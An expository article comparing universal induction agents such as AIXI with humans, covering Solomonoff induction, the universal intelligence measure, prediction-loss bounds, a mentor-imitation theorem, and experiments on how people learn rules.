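# How universal induction agents such as AIXI compare with humans in simple environments

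## Universal induction, AIXI and how an agent's performance is measured

Universal induction is a theory of how to learn from experience without prior knowledge of the subject. The learner keeps every explanation that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent that learns in this way and acts to collect as much reward as it can expect. No agent does better on average across all the environments that a program could generate, when simpler environments count for more. But an agent with the best average can still do worse than another in a particular environment, and people live and play in a small part of that range, to which evolution and schooling have adapted them. What it means for AIXI to outperform a person, or the reverse, therefore depends on what counts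 as an environment and how one combines performance across many of them.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a coin game as an example. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, keeps both coins (a dollar in all) after a right guess and gets nothing after a wrong one. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess "one". If the coins are heavily biased, another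 guess may be better, and a good player would notice this after some rounds and switch.

A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives the probability of each observation and reward. Neither definition depends on inner workings, so a policy can be a chess program, a table of answers or a person pressing keys. Since only the choices affect the score, the theory treats an agent and its policy as the same thing, which allows a human and AIXI to be measured on the same scale.

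Reinforcement learning methods commonly assume that the next state depends only on the present one, or that the rules stay fixed over time. AIXI needs neither assumption (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Its environment may respond to something the agent did a thousand steps earlier, and it may contain other agents, provided that a program could simulate them.

Performance in one environment is the expected total reward, and here time causes some trouble. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and another that spends 80 cycles trying things out, at an average of 0.2, before earning 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 it trails, by about 900 to 936. The usual remedy is to shrink rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay, but a factor of 0.95 amounts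 to planning about 20 cycles ahead, and for any such horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore put the burden on the environment. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so that the value of policy π in environment μ is simply

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1,$$

where r_i is the reward in cycle i and **E** stands for the expected value. Any preference for early or late reward is then a feature of the environment. Others keep the shrinking factor: Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, rescale the discounted sum so that it too lies between 0 and 1. Either way, each pair of policy and environment yields one number.

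### Simplicity as program length

Combining many such numbers into a single score requires weights, and the weights cannot be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter first restrict the class to computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can calculate that heads and tails are equally likely, even though no program can be relied on to reproduce a particular run of coin flips.

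They then give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They illustrate this with an intelligence test question that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rules 2k and 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the sequence, both fit these four numbers, but the first gives 10 as the next number and the second gives 58. Nearly everyone answers 10, which the test marks as correct.

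Kolmogorov complexity turns this preference into a number. Fix a reference machine U, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer able to run any program; choosing one is in effect choosing a programming language. The complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print it:

$$K_U(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A long string of random bits almost always has high complexity, since there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. To apply K to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable ones and take the complexity of each environment's number.

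K depends on U, but only within limits. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This is because each machine can simulate the other. With an interpreter for U, U′ can run any program written for U, and the interpreter adds only its own length to the program. The same is true in reverse, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for reasonable machines, but the theorem guarantees only that it stays the same however complex x becomes. For two objects of a few bits each, changing the machine can reverse which one is more complex.

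An environment μ with complexity K(μ) gets weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit of program length halves the weight. No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1. The weights can therefore serve as prior probabilities, meaning degrees of belief before any evidence. The standard universal prior uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)), but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the term more broadly, for any assignment that gives every environment in the class some positive weight and whose weights sum to at most 1.

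A second way to define nearly the same prior is to run the reference machine with random bits as its program and assign each sequence the probability that the output begins with it. A particular 5-bit program has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring and an 8-bit one a 1 in 256 chance, so the prior favours simple outputs without an explicit preference for simplicity. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the two versions agree up to a constant factor for predicting sequences.

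### Solomonoff induction, worked through with two buttons

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, makes predictions by starting from the universal prior and updating it with Bayes' rule. The update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what just happened, then rescales the weights.

Suppose an agent can press a button A. On the reference machine, the hypothesis "button A always gives a reward" takes 5 bits, and "button A gives a reward only on odd steps" takes 8. (These lengths are invented; real programs would be longer.) The prior weights are 2^(−5) = 1/32 and 2^(−8) = 1/256, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of "always". At step 1 the agent presses A and receives a reward. Both hypotheses gave this outcome probability 1, so the odds remain 8 to 1. If these were the only two hypotheses, the agent would now expect a reward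 at step 2 with probability 8/9. It presses A again and receives nothing. This was impossible under "always", so the weight of that hypothesis falls to zero and all the remaining weight is on "odd steps".

In the full theory, the same calculation covers infinitely many hypotheses. After step 2, "A gives a reward only once" and "A gives a reward on steps 1, 4, 9 and so on" both remain possible, each with a share of the weight that depends on its length. Hypotheses that involve chance lose weight more slowly. For example, "A gives a reward nine times in ten" keeps a tenth of its weight after the missing reward and can regain weight later. For sequences that follow a fixed computable rule, the total number of wrong predictions is finite.

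Solomonoff's setting has no actions, so the sequence does not depend on what the predictor does. When an agent chooses which button to press, its choice affects what it learns. If it had pressed a different button at step 2, it would have learned nothing new about A, and the odds would still be 8 to 1. A rule for choosing actions has to take this effect into account.

### The AIXI action rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step k of a lifetime of m steps, AIXI takes the action

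$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that, when it receives the actions a₁ to a_m, returns exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to o_m r_m. The observations and rewards up to step k − 1 have already happened, and the rest belong to one imagined future. Each such program adds 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length, so the sum is the weight of that future. Learning in this formula consists only of excluding programs that contradict the past. Although the programs are deterministic, the formula also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

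The square bracket holds the total reward the imagined future would bring from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the environment's possible responses, and each maximum picks the best action once the agent has seen the response. They alternate because the agent's choice at step 5 may depend on what it saw at step 4. A chess program searches its tree in a similar way, but it assumes a hostile opponent, while AIXI averages over possible responses. The "arg max" stands for the action with the highest expected total reward.

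In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu compare AIXI to an ideal scientist who keeps every theory that fits the data and considers the simpler ones more probable. Given a machine U and a lifetime m, AIXI's rule for choosing actions determines every action except when there is a tie, but no computer can evaluate the rule exactly.

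AIXI's formula contains no instruction to explore, but AIXI explores when the expected gain is large enough. For example, a second button B could give a steady reward of 0.95 under both hypotheses, while a reward from A is worth 1 and the odds after the first step remain 8 to 1 in favour of "always". At step 2, A's expected reward is 8/9, or about 0.89, which is less than B's, so an agent with no later steps would press B. But pressing A reveals which hypothesis is true. If "always" is true, A gives 0.05 more than B on every later even step. The probability of this is 8/9, so the expected gain from knowing is about 0.044 for each later even step. Pressing A lowers the expected reward at step 2 by about 0.061, so the agent presses A if two or more even steps are still to come. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its reward,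 and stops when it is certain enough.

We can write out the totals for a lifetime of six steps. An agent that follows the action rule and considers only these two hypotheses tests A at step 2. Depending on the result, it then stays with A or switches to B on even steps.

| Policy | Total if A always pays (probability 8/9) | Total if A pays on odd steps (probability 1/9) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
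| Test A at step 2, then adapt | 6.00 | 4.90 | 5.88 |
| A on odd steps, B on even steps | 5.85 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| A at every step | 6.00 | 3.00 | 5.67 |

The adapting agent has the best average. But in the world where A gives a reward only on odd steps, it scores 4.90, while a fixed habit that involves no learning scores 5.85. Someone who had grown up with buttons that worked only on odd steps might well have that habit.

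### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy π as its expected total reward in each environment, times the weight of that environment, summed over the class E of all computable environments with bounded reward:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

It is the last column of the table, extended to infinitely many columns of results.

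The proof that AIXI has the highest intelligence score is short. The mixture environment combines all the environments into one, with each contributing its probabilities in proportion to its weight. It is itself an environment, and Kim and Lee define AIXI as the policy that is optimal in it. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so a policy's expected reward in the mixture equals the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the individual environments. Leike and Hutter state this as an identity in which a policy's intelligence score equals its value in the mixture. AIXI maximises that value by definition, so it also maximises the score.

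The argument requires the measure and AIXI to use the same class of environments and the same weights. As Leike and Hutter stress, AIXI is the most intelligent policy on this measure if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. Their class of environments also differs slightly from Legg and Hutter's, because it includes environments that may stop responding. Neither point weakens the theorem, but both show that it follows from definitions rather than from testing AIXI against other agents. The measure and the agent come from the same equation, and Legg and Hutter openly say that they derived one from the other. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every individual environment, but that no agent has a higher expected reward under the prior.

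Legg and Hutter consider several ordinary agents to see whether the measure ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even the simplest regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, has a very high value in the environment "chess", but that environment carries a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing elsewhere. They place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after each observation. The crude learner still misses some very simple patterns. One of their test environments gives a reward whenever the action differs from the previous one, but the table doesn't record previous actions. In another, the agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward or climb for none, and sliding down earns sixteen times what resting would earn in the same cycle. An agent that looks only one step ahead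 never climbs on purpose. Remembering more fixes the first problem, looking further ahead fixes the second, and both changes raise the score.

These rankings are plausible, but they are argued rather than calculated, because K is incomputable and nobody can work out Υ for any of these agents. Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex agents it is usually hard to prove which of two scores higher. They are more tentative about people. They think a person should be able to spot and exploit the structure of an extremely simple environment, but they do not know how people would do in more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. They wonder whether people would score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and leave the question to experiment.

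### Three choices behind any comparison with people

The formula for Υ contains two choices that someone comparing AIXI with people could make differently, and it is silent about a third.

The sum runs over a set of environments called the environment class. Legg and Hutter use all computable environments with bounded reward, but the class could be narrower, such as only card games or only tasks that a person can do at a keyboard. Genewein and colleagues mention the criticism that an average over all computable environments is the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in our world, and reply that a narrower class introduces strong assumptions of its own.

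An agent's score also depends on the weight given to each environment in the class. The standard weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is perfect there, but the environment still has a tiny weight. One could instead weight environments by how often people encounter them. There are also many universal priors to choose from, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with some of them AIXI never settles into acting optimally.

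Υ scores an agent only on reward, and its definition has the environment wait for each action. An agent that needs a billion years for every move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves at once. People have to answer in limited time with the brain they have. A comparison can either count the time and memory that both people and AIXI use, or ignore AIXI's use of them.

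## The view that AIXI sets an upper limit on human performance

Hutter, Legg and several colleagues accept the choices built into the universal intelligence measure. If those choices are accepted, it follows from the definitions that no person can score higher than AIXI. They also rely on a theorem about prediction that limits how far anyone can outperform a universal learner, even on a single sequence that suits them.

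### Where people fall on the scale

Legg and Hutter consider the measure fair because it covers a huge range of environments. An IQ score only ranks a person relative to other people, and human intelligence tests cover the abilities that people consider important. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies and robots, so they weighted tasks by program length, which does not depend on the senses or culture of any species.

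On this scale, breadth counts for more than skill at one task. Legg and Hutter compare the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. This suggests that humans would rank above specialised programs, although Legg and Hutter leave their exact rank to experiment. According to them, a very high score would require good results in most simple environments and reasonable results in many complex ones.

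On this view, a single defeat does not count against AIXI. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note, and one who answers "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has learned to say "yes", but the questioner intends to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the choice most likely to succeed given what the player knew. They could give the same reply if a person beat AIXI in one odd environment. The reply is weaker if people win reliably across many environments of the same kind, since luck would not explain that.

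Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, restated the position in 2026. They describe a continuum of intelligence on which a human-level system matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Much further along, a superintelligent system outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. They place AIXI at the end of the continuum, which real systems can only approach from below.

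Genewein and colleagues' 2026 version of this view includes more concessions than the 2007 version. Besides granting that AIXI is not the best agent in every environment, they accept that a specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks, though they expect AIXI to do better eventually as the set widens towards all computable tasks. They also insist that AIXI be compared with agents that have had equal experience. AIXI is a learning rule, so a trained language model should be compared with AIXI after it has received the same training data. The same applies to adults, who have decades of experience and may beat a newly started AIXI at a card game only because they have seen cards before.

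One might care only about tasks that interest people. Genewein and colleagues reply that strictly limiting the set of tasks in this way would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They suggest a softer, probabilistic restriction instead.

### Why no computable predictor can stay far ahead

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues state that, on average over all computable environments, Solomonoff induction has the lowest total prediction error and makes the fewest mistakes. A separate result, which has a short proof, applies to each individual sequence.

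Let ν be any computable process that produces a sequence of symbols, and let ν(x) be the probability it gives to a sequence that begins with x. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum of these probabilities:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. If μ is the process that really produces the data, then

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

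This property, called dominance, means that the mixture always assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true process assigns them.

The next step is to turn probabilities into a score. When a symbol arrives to which the predictor had given probability p, the predictor loses −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/1024 costs ten. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the total loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of its probability. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality therefore gives, for the first n symbols,

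$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n})\ \le\ -\log_2 \mu(x_{1:n})+K(\mu).$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss. The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the true process from the start. The difference never exceeds K(μ) bits, however long the sequence continues.

Suppose a 20-bit program prints an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Someone who knows the program loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits over the entire sequence. If it always predicts the more probable symbol, it makes at most 20 mistakes, because it loses at least one bit whenever it gives the right symbol a probability of half or less. There may be far fewer mistakes, because the loss is larger when the right symbol had a lower probability. A mistake where that probability was only 1/1024 would account for 10 of the 20 bits. Giving the right symbol a probability of 90% loses about 0.15 bits, so the mixture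 can give it a probability of 90% or less at most 131 times.

For a random process, the limit applies to the extra loss compared with someone who knows the probabilities. Suppose a 20-bit program describes a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone who knows the bias loses about 0.47 bits per toss on average, or 469 bits in a thousand tosses. The mixture loses at most 20 bits more than that person on the same tosses, however many there are.

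### A person as one of the hypotheses

The derivation never used the fact that μ was the true process. The inequality holds for every process in the mixture and for any data at all. So let h stand for a person's own predictions, that is, the probabilities they would give for the next symbol after any possible beginning. If a program could calculate those probabilities, then h is one of the processes in the mixture, and

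$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 h(x)+K(h)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

A person can therefore get ahead of the mixture by at most K(h) bits in total, but there is no limit to how far they can fall behind. For example, if the output of a 20-bit program looks random to people, someone who can do no better than even odds loses 1,000 bits in the first 1,000 digits, while the mixture loses at most 20.

But K(h) may be enormous, because a program that predicts as a particular adult does must contain whatever knowledge the adult uses, perhaps including a language and a lifetime of memories. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best compression programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English text, while people needed about 1 because they could draw on general knowledge. Suppose that a reader's predictions take a billion bits to program (an invented figure) and that the mixture trails this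 reader by the same half a bit per character. The reader could keep that lead for two billion characters, or about sixty years of reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute, before reaching the limit.

The theorem limits the lead that prior knowledge gives a person to K(h), which is large enough to allow the person to stay ahead for a lifetime. The actual lead could be much smaller, because the mixture might learn English much faster than the limit requires. If the mixture had received all the text the person had read, the lead could be small or absent.

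The argument also assumes that human predictions are computable. Genewein and colleagues assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, a view they describe as widely accepted but disputed. They mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. If he is right about the brain, a person's predictions might not be among the hypotheses, and the limit might not apply to them.

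Experiments usually count right answers, and the limit does not apply unchanged to those counts. When there are two possible symbols, a person who gives the right one a 51% probability guesses correctly and a person who gives it 49% does not, yet their losses differ by less than 0.06 bits. Over many such close predictions, the gap in right answers could be large while the gap in bits stays small. The theorem also covers only prediction. An agent that acts has no comparable guarantee in general, because one bad action can do permanent harm.

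### Matching a human mentor in the limit

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a result about acting that compares a universal-style learner with a mentor, who may be a human. The learner updates its beliefs about the environment as AIXI does, but chooses its actions more cautiously than AIXI. It considers the most probable environments, taking just enough of them to cover a fixed share β of its total belief, for example 95%. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those environments is highest.

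Such pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it can let the mentor make any decision. The agent also keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one environment and one mentor hypothesis at random, in proportion to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that environment. It lets the real mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random positive margin, or if that estimate is zero.

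Cohen and Hutter show that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^{m}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right]\ \ge\ 0,$$

where π^β is the agent's pessimistic policy, π^m is the mentor's, and V is the expected discounted reward from time t onward, given the history h_{<t}. The probability that the agent asks for help also falls to zero.

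The proof is by contradiction. If the mentor's policy stayed clearly better at infinitely many steps, the agent would keep handing control to the mentor often enough to learn where that policy leads. Its predictions of the results would become accurate, first one step ahead, then two, and so on. Any advantage of the mentor would then have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it too small to matter.

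The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, choosing "heads" gives a reward of 1 and choosing "tails" gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so it averages 0.75. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The true environment belongs to a countable set of hypotheses (one that could be written as a list, even an infinite one), and the agent gives it a positive prior probability.
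- The same is true of the mentor's policy, so the human must be among the agent's hypotheses here too.
- Every reward that the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive minimum.
- The mentor answers whenever the agent asks.

The first condition is mild in principle, since the set can include every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. But the agent is practical to run only with very simple sets of hypotheses. The human could also remain better than the agent for any length of time. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance guarantee for agents in general environments, except for guarantees about an agent's errors in predicting the results of its own policy.

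The formula compares the two policies from the position the agent has already reached, so it ignores any reward the agent lost earlier. If an early mistake ruined the agent's prospects, the mentor's prospects from that position would be poor as well. A second theorem in the paper addresses this risk. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes, by its own choice, a given kind of unprecedented event. This is because its hypotheses include a world in which the event would end all reward, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent continues to take that world into account.

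In this setting the agent learns partly by handing control to the human. Cohen and Hutter therefore show that a universal-style learner can catch up with a person it can consult, which is different from comparing the two when each learns alone.

### Do people learn by looking for short programs?

Some researchers hold that people learn roughly by favouring simple explanations. If so, AIXI is an idealised version of how people already learn, and the two should often agree in simple environments. The limit on how far a person can outperform AIXI does not depend on this claim, because it applies to any computable predictor, including one that prefers complicated explanations.

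Psychologists have tested the idea with patterns that short programs generate. In *Learning sequential patterns from graphical programs*, participants played Track-A-Mole, a game in which they predicted the moves of a cartoon mole. They often needed only a few observations to learn richly structured movements. Features related to a program's complexity and compressibility predicted how easily participants learned it.

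Mills, Tenenbaum and Cheyette (2023), in *Human Spatiotemporal Pattern Learning as Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, used a similar task. Participants watched a dot move around a plane and repeatedly clicked where they expected it to appear next. The researchers compared these predictions with several models, including standard statistical methods for extending a series. A "language of thought" model, which treats hypotheses as programs in a mental language, best explained how people learned. In a follow-up, Mills, Coates and colleagues (2024) gave sequences to adults, children and monkeys. The program-learning model fitted adults best. Monkeys learned only the simplest sequences, such as straight lines, and a simple extrapolation strategy described their behaviour better. Children as a group fell in between. This contrast suggests that the program model is not so flexible that it would fit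 any learner, although it is only the best of the models the researchers tried.

*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed comparison. Participants tried to learn hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. They had 11 trials for each rule, and on each trial they saw an input list, typed the output they expected, and then saw the right answer. One easy rule repeats every number, so that 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7, and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. About half of the participants never learned a harder rule, which returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers.

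The analysis covered 389 people and 100 rules. Mean accuracy was 52%, ranging from 4% to 87% for individual rules. This is far above chance, which Rule and colleagues put at about 1 in 10³⁰ for typing a correct list by luck. Programming experience made little difference, with averages of 49% for people who reported none and 53% for those with significant academic or professional experience. Rule and colleagues had excluded 106 of the original 498 participants for signs of low effort, including very few correct answers, and excluding them could have inflated mean accuracy. But accuracy was higher in a replication, where the same criteria removed only one person.

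They gave the same rules to six computer models:

| Model | How it finds a rule | Performance with a large search budget |
|---|---|---|
| MPL | Makes random changes to a program, using built-in ways of revising programs | Close to people |
| Fleet | Makes random changes to a program | Close to people |
| Codex | An early language model for code writes a Python program | Learns about as many rules as a person at the 25th percentile |
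| Enumerate | Tries programs roughly from shortest to longest | At or below the 25th percentile |
| Metagol | Searches exhaustively for a logical proof | At or below the 25th percentile |
| RobustFill | A neural network proposes programs | At or below the 25th percentile |

MPL and Fleet both balance a program's simplicity against how well it fits the examples, as Solomonoff induction does. MPL, which Rule and colleagues designed, also comes close to human performance with much less search. With 5,000 steps per trial instead of 500,000, it still learned rules at 84% or more of its earlier rate, while Fleet's rate fell sharply. Rule and colleagues estimate that a person who responds slowly has time for 3,000 to 6,000 steps if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds.

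Enumerate's method is the closest of the six to universal induction. It predicts with the first program it finds that fits all the examples so far, and it was one of the models furthest from human performance. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so it could not find most of the rules even with over a million steps per trial. With unlimited time it would find any rule that its language can express, so its poor result is not evidence against the ideal theory. The result does suggest that people find short programs in some other way.

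A good fit also depends on the language researchers use to measure simplicity. MPL and Fleet can express the same programs, but MPL does better with little search because its extra operations, such as finding what several examples have in common, make some of those programs easier to describe. Rule and colleagues chose operations suited to lists, and most of their 100 rules call for kinds of reasoning that MPL can use. They say that different building blocks would almost certainly have given different results. So the experiment supports a preference for simplicity in a language that suits the task, but it does not show that people's expectations follow the weights 2^(−K) on any standard reference machine.

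Similar overall accuracy does not mean that people and the model learn in the same way. MPL never gave a correct answer for 12 of the rules, all of which involve repeating a step within the solution. These included finding the largest number, adding up the list and reversing it. People averaged well above 50% on each of these three. They had the most trouble with a rule that takes only a sentence to state: use the first two numbers to pick out a stretch of the remaining list.

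## The view that people do better in the environments they are adapted to

Evolution has given people expectations about objects, space and other creatures. Culture has added language and arithmetic, and each person's experience has added more. Where these expectations hold, a person can act sensibly in a new situation from the start. A learner that spreads its belief over all computable worlds must first find out which one it is in, and it makes mistakes meanwhile. In the two-button example, the fixed habit beat the adapting agent by 5.85 to 4.90 for this reason.

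In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology, to list the assumptions people may be born with. According to this theory, people are born expecting objects to hold together, continue to exist and affect each other only by contact. They also expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals, and they have a basic sense of small numbers, distance and direction. Chollet regards such assumptions as the source of people's ability to learn quickly, not as a limit on it. He adds that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

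AIXI still has the best average performance over all computable worlds, but that average may not matter to someone who lives in only one of them. The weights used in the average are also disputed. Legg and Hutter favour short programs by appealing to Occam's razor, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal.

### What a good prior is worth in bits

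Consider a sequence of zeros and ones that follows a fixed rule, and a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses each predict every symbol with certainty. The prior weights add up to 1, and only one hypothesis, h, fits the sequence throughout. The probability that the predictor gives to the first n symbols is the combined prior weight of all the hypotheses that fit them. As the other hypotheses fail, this combined weight falls towards the weight of h alone, so the total loss approaches

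$$L=-\log_2 w(h),$$

where w(h) is the prior weight of h.

Suppose the universal prior gives h a weight of 2^(−20) and a person's prior gives it 2^(−5). The universal learner loses 20 bits in total and the person loses 5, a difference of 15 bits however long the sequence continues.

But at most 32 sequences can each have a weight of 2^(−5), and any weight a person puts on them leaves less for other sequences. Suppose the person gives another sequence only 2^(−60), while the universal prior again gives it 2^(−20). If that sequence occurs, the person loses 60 bits, 40 more than the universal learner. Someone who meets only these two sequences therefore loses fewer bits on average than the universal learner if the familiar one occurs more than 8 times in 11.

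The effect on right answers depends on when the losses occur. For simplicity, suppose each new symbol rules out half of the remaining weight until only the true hypothesis is left. The learner loses one bit in each of these rounds and can only guess. The person then needs 5 rounds to learn the familiar sequence and 60 to learn the unfamiliar one, while the universal learner needs 20 for either. The table gives the expected share of right answers.

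| Rounds played | Person, familiar sequence | Universal learner, either sequence | Person, unfamiliar sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 90% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 99.975% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

On the familiar sequence, the person leads by 7.5 right answers after 20 rounds, which is enough to decide the game. The lead is still 7.5 after 10,000 rounds, when hardly anyone would notice it. Having narrow expectations also doesn't put the person at a disadvantage in a short game, because neither learner can work out the unfamiliar sequence within 20 rounds, so both are guessing.

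The 15 bits can still matter in a long game. If a wrong answer in the first few rounds is fatal, as it may be for someone choosing which mushrooms to eat, a learner that gives one never reaches the rounds in which it would have caught up.

The same reasoning shows which prior is best for a particular world. Let P(h) be the share of occasions on which a learner actually meets sequence h. The average total loss with prior w is

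$$\sum_h P(h)\,\bigl[-\log_2 w(h)\bigr],$$

and this is smallest when w equals P. Any other prior loses more on average, and that includes the universal prior unless sequences happen to turn up in proportion to its weights. If evolution and experience have brought a person's expectations close to P, the person can beat a universal learner on average in that person's own world. The dominance argument still limits the lead: on average it cannot exceed the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates P.

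This limit is small for a world that a very short program can describe. Humans can keep a large lead only in a world that takes many bits to describe, as English text does, though such a world may still feel simple to them.

Wei Dai's *Frequentist Magic vs Bayesian Magic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relies on a limit of the same kind. One reader objected that the constants in such limits "could be terrible" and that nothing guarantees that they aren't.

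### Giving AIXI everything that people have observed

Contributors to LessWrong argued in 2009 about whether an agent that is optimal over all computable environments performs worse in ours as a result. One thought that it almost certainly does, and that nobody should want an agent that makes this trade. Another thought the problem was easy to fix by giving the agent all past observations, which it should use better than people do if it is optimal.

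The critic replied that many environments would still be consistent with those observations, and that the agent would have to give up some performance to handle them all. The other contributor answered that the agent would do badly only in improbable environments, which is what a person should want too. The critic accepted this for an agent with enough knowledge in a usable form.

The remaining case was programs that people could run. The proposer had suggested feeding in the raw contents of the Internet Archive, because the agent would need only a fixed number of extra bits to handle an unfamiliar format. The critic replied that the archive is a long string of characters to a new learner, which does not know what the characters refer to or how they relate to its own observations. Finding out could be nearly as hard as learning without the archive. People could first translate their knowledge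 into a usable form, but then they would be doing the work that the universal learner was meant to do.

For AIXI itself, the proposer's argument is sound. AIXI already includes every program that could interpret the archive, and the length of the right one limits how much AIXI loses while learning which it is. The size of the human genome also puts a rough limit on how much of the human head start can be innate. The genome has about three billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so people inherit at most about six billion bits through it, or less than a gigabyte. (This leaves out the machinery of the cell and the laws of chemistry, which a full description would need.) Everything else an adult knows came from experience, and AIXI could receive the same experience.

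The critic's reply about practical programs has weakened since 2009. Large language models start with almost no knowledge of language and learn a great deal from raw text, without being told what the words refer to. But they are an imperfect counterexample, because engineers chose designs that suit this kind of data.

The critic had made a broader claim, that every workable approximation to universal induction depends on outside knowledge. An approximation has to skip most hypotheses, and choosing which ones to skip requires some idea of what the world is like. Video compression works well because engineers, rather than a universal search, discovered that each frame resembles the one before and built this into the software. An opponent replied that nobody had shown that all approximations must work this way, and that a good one might remain general. They did not settle the point.

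### How long a general learner needs to catch up

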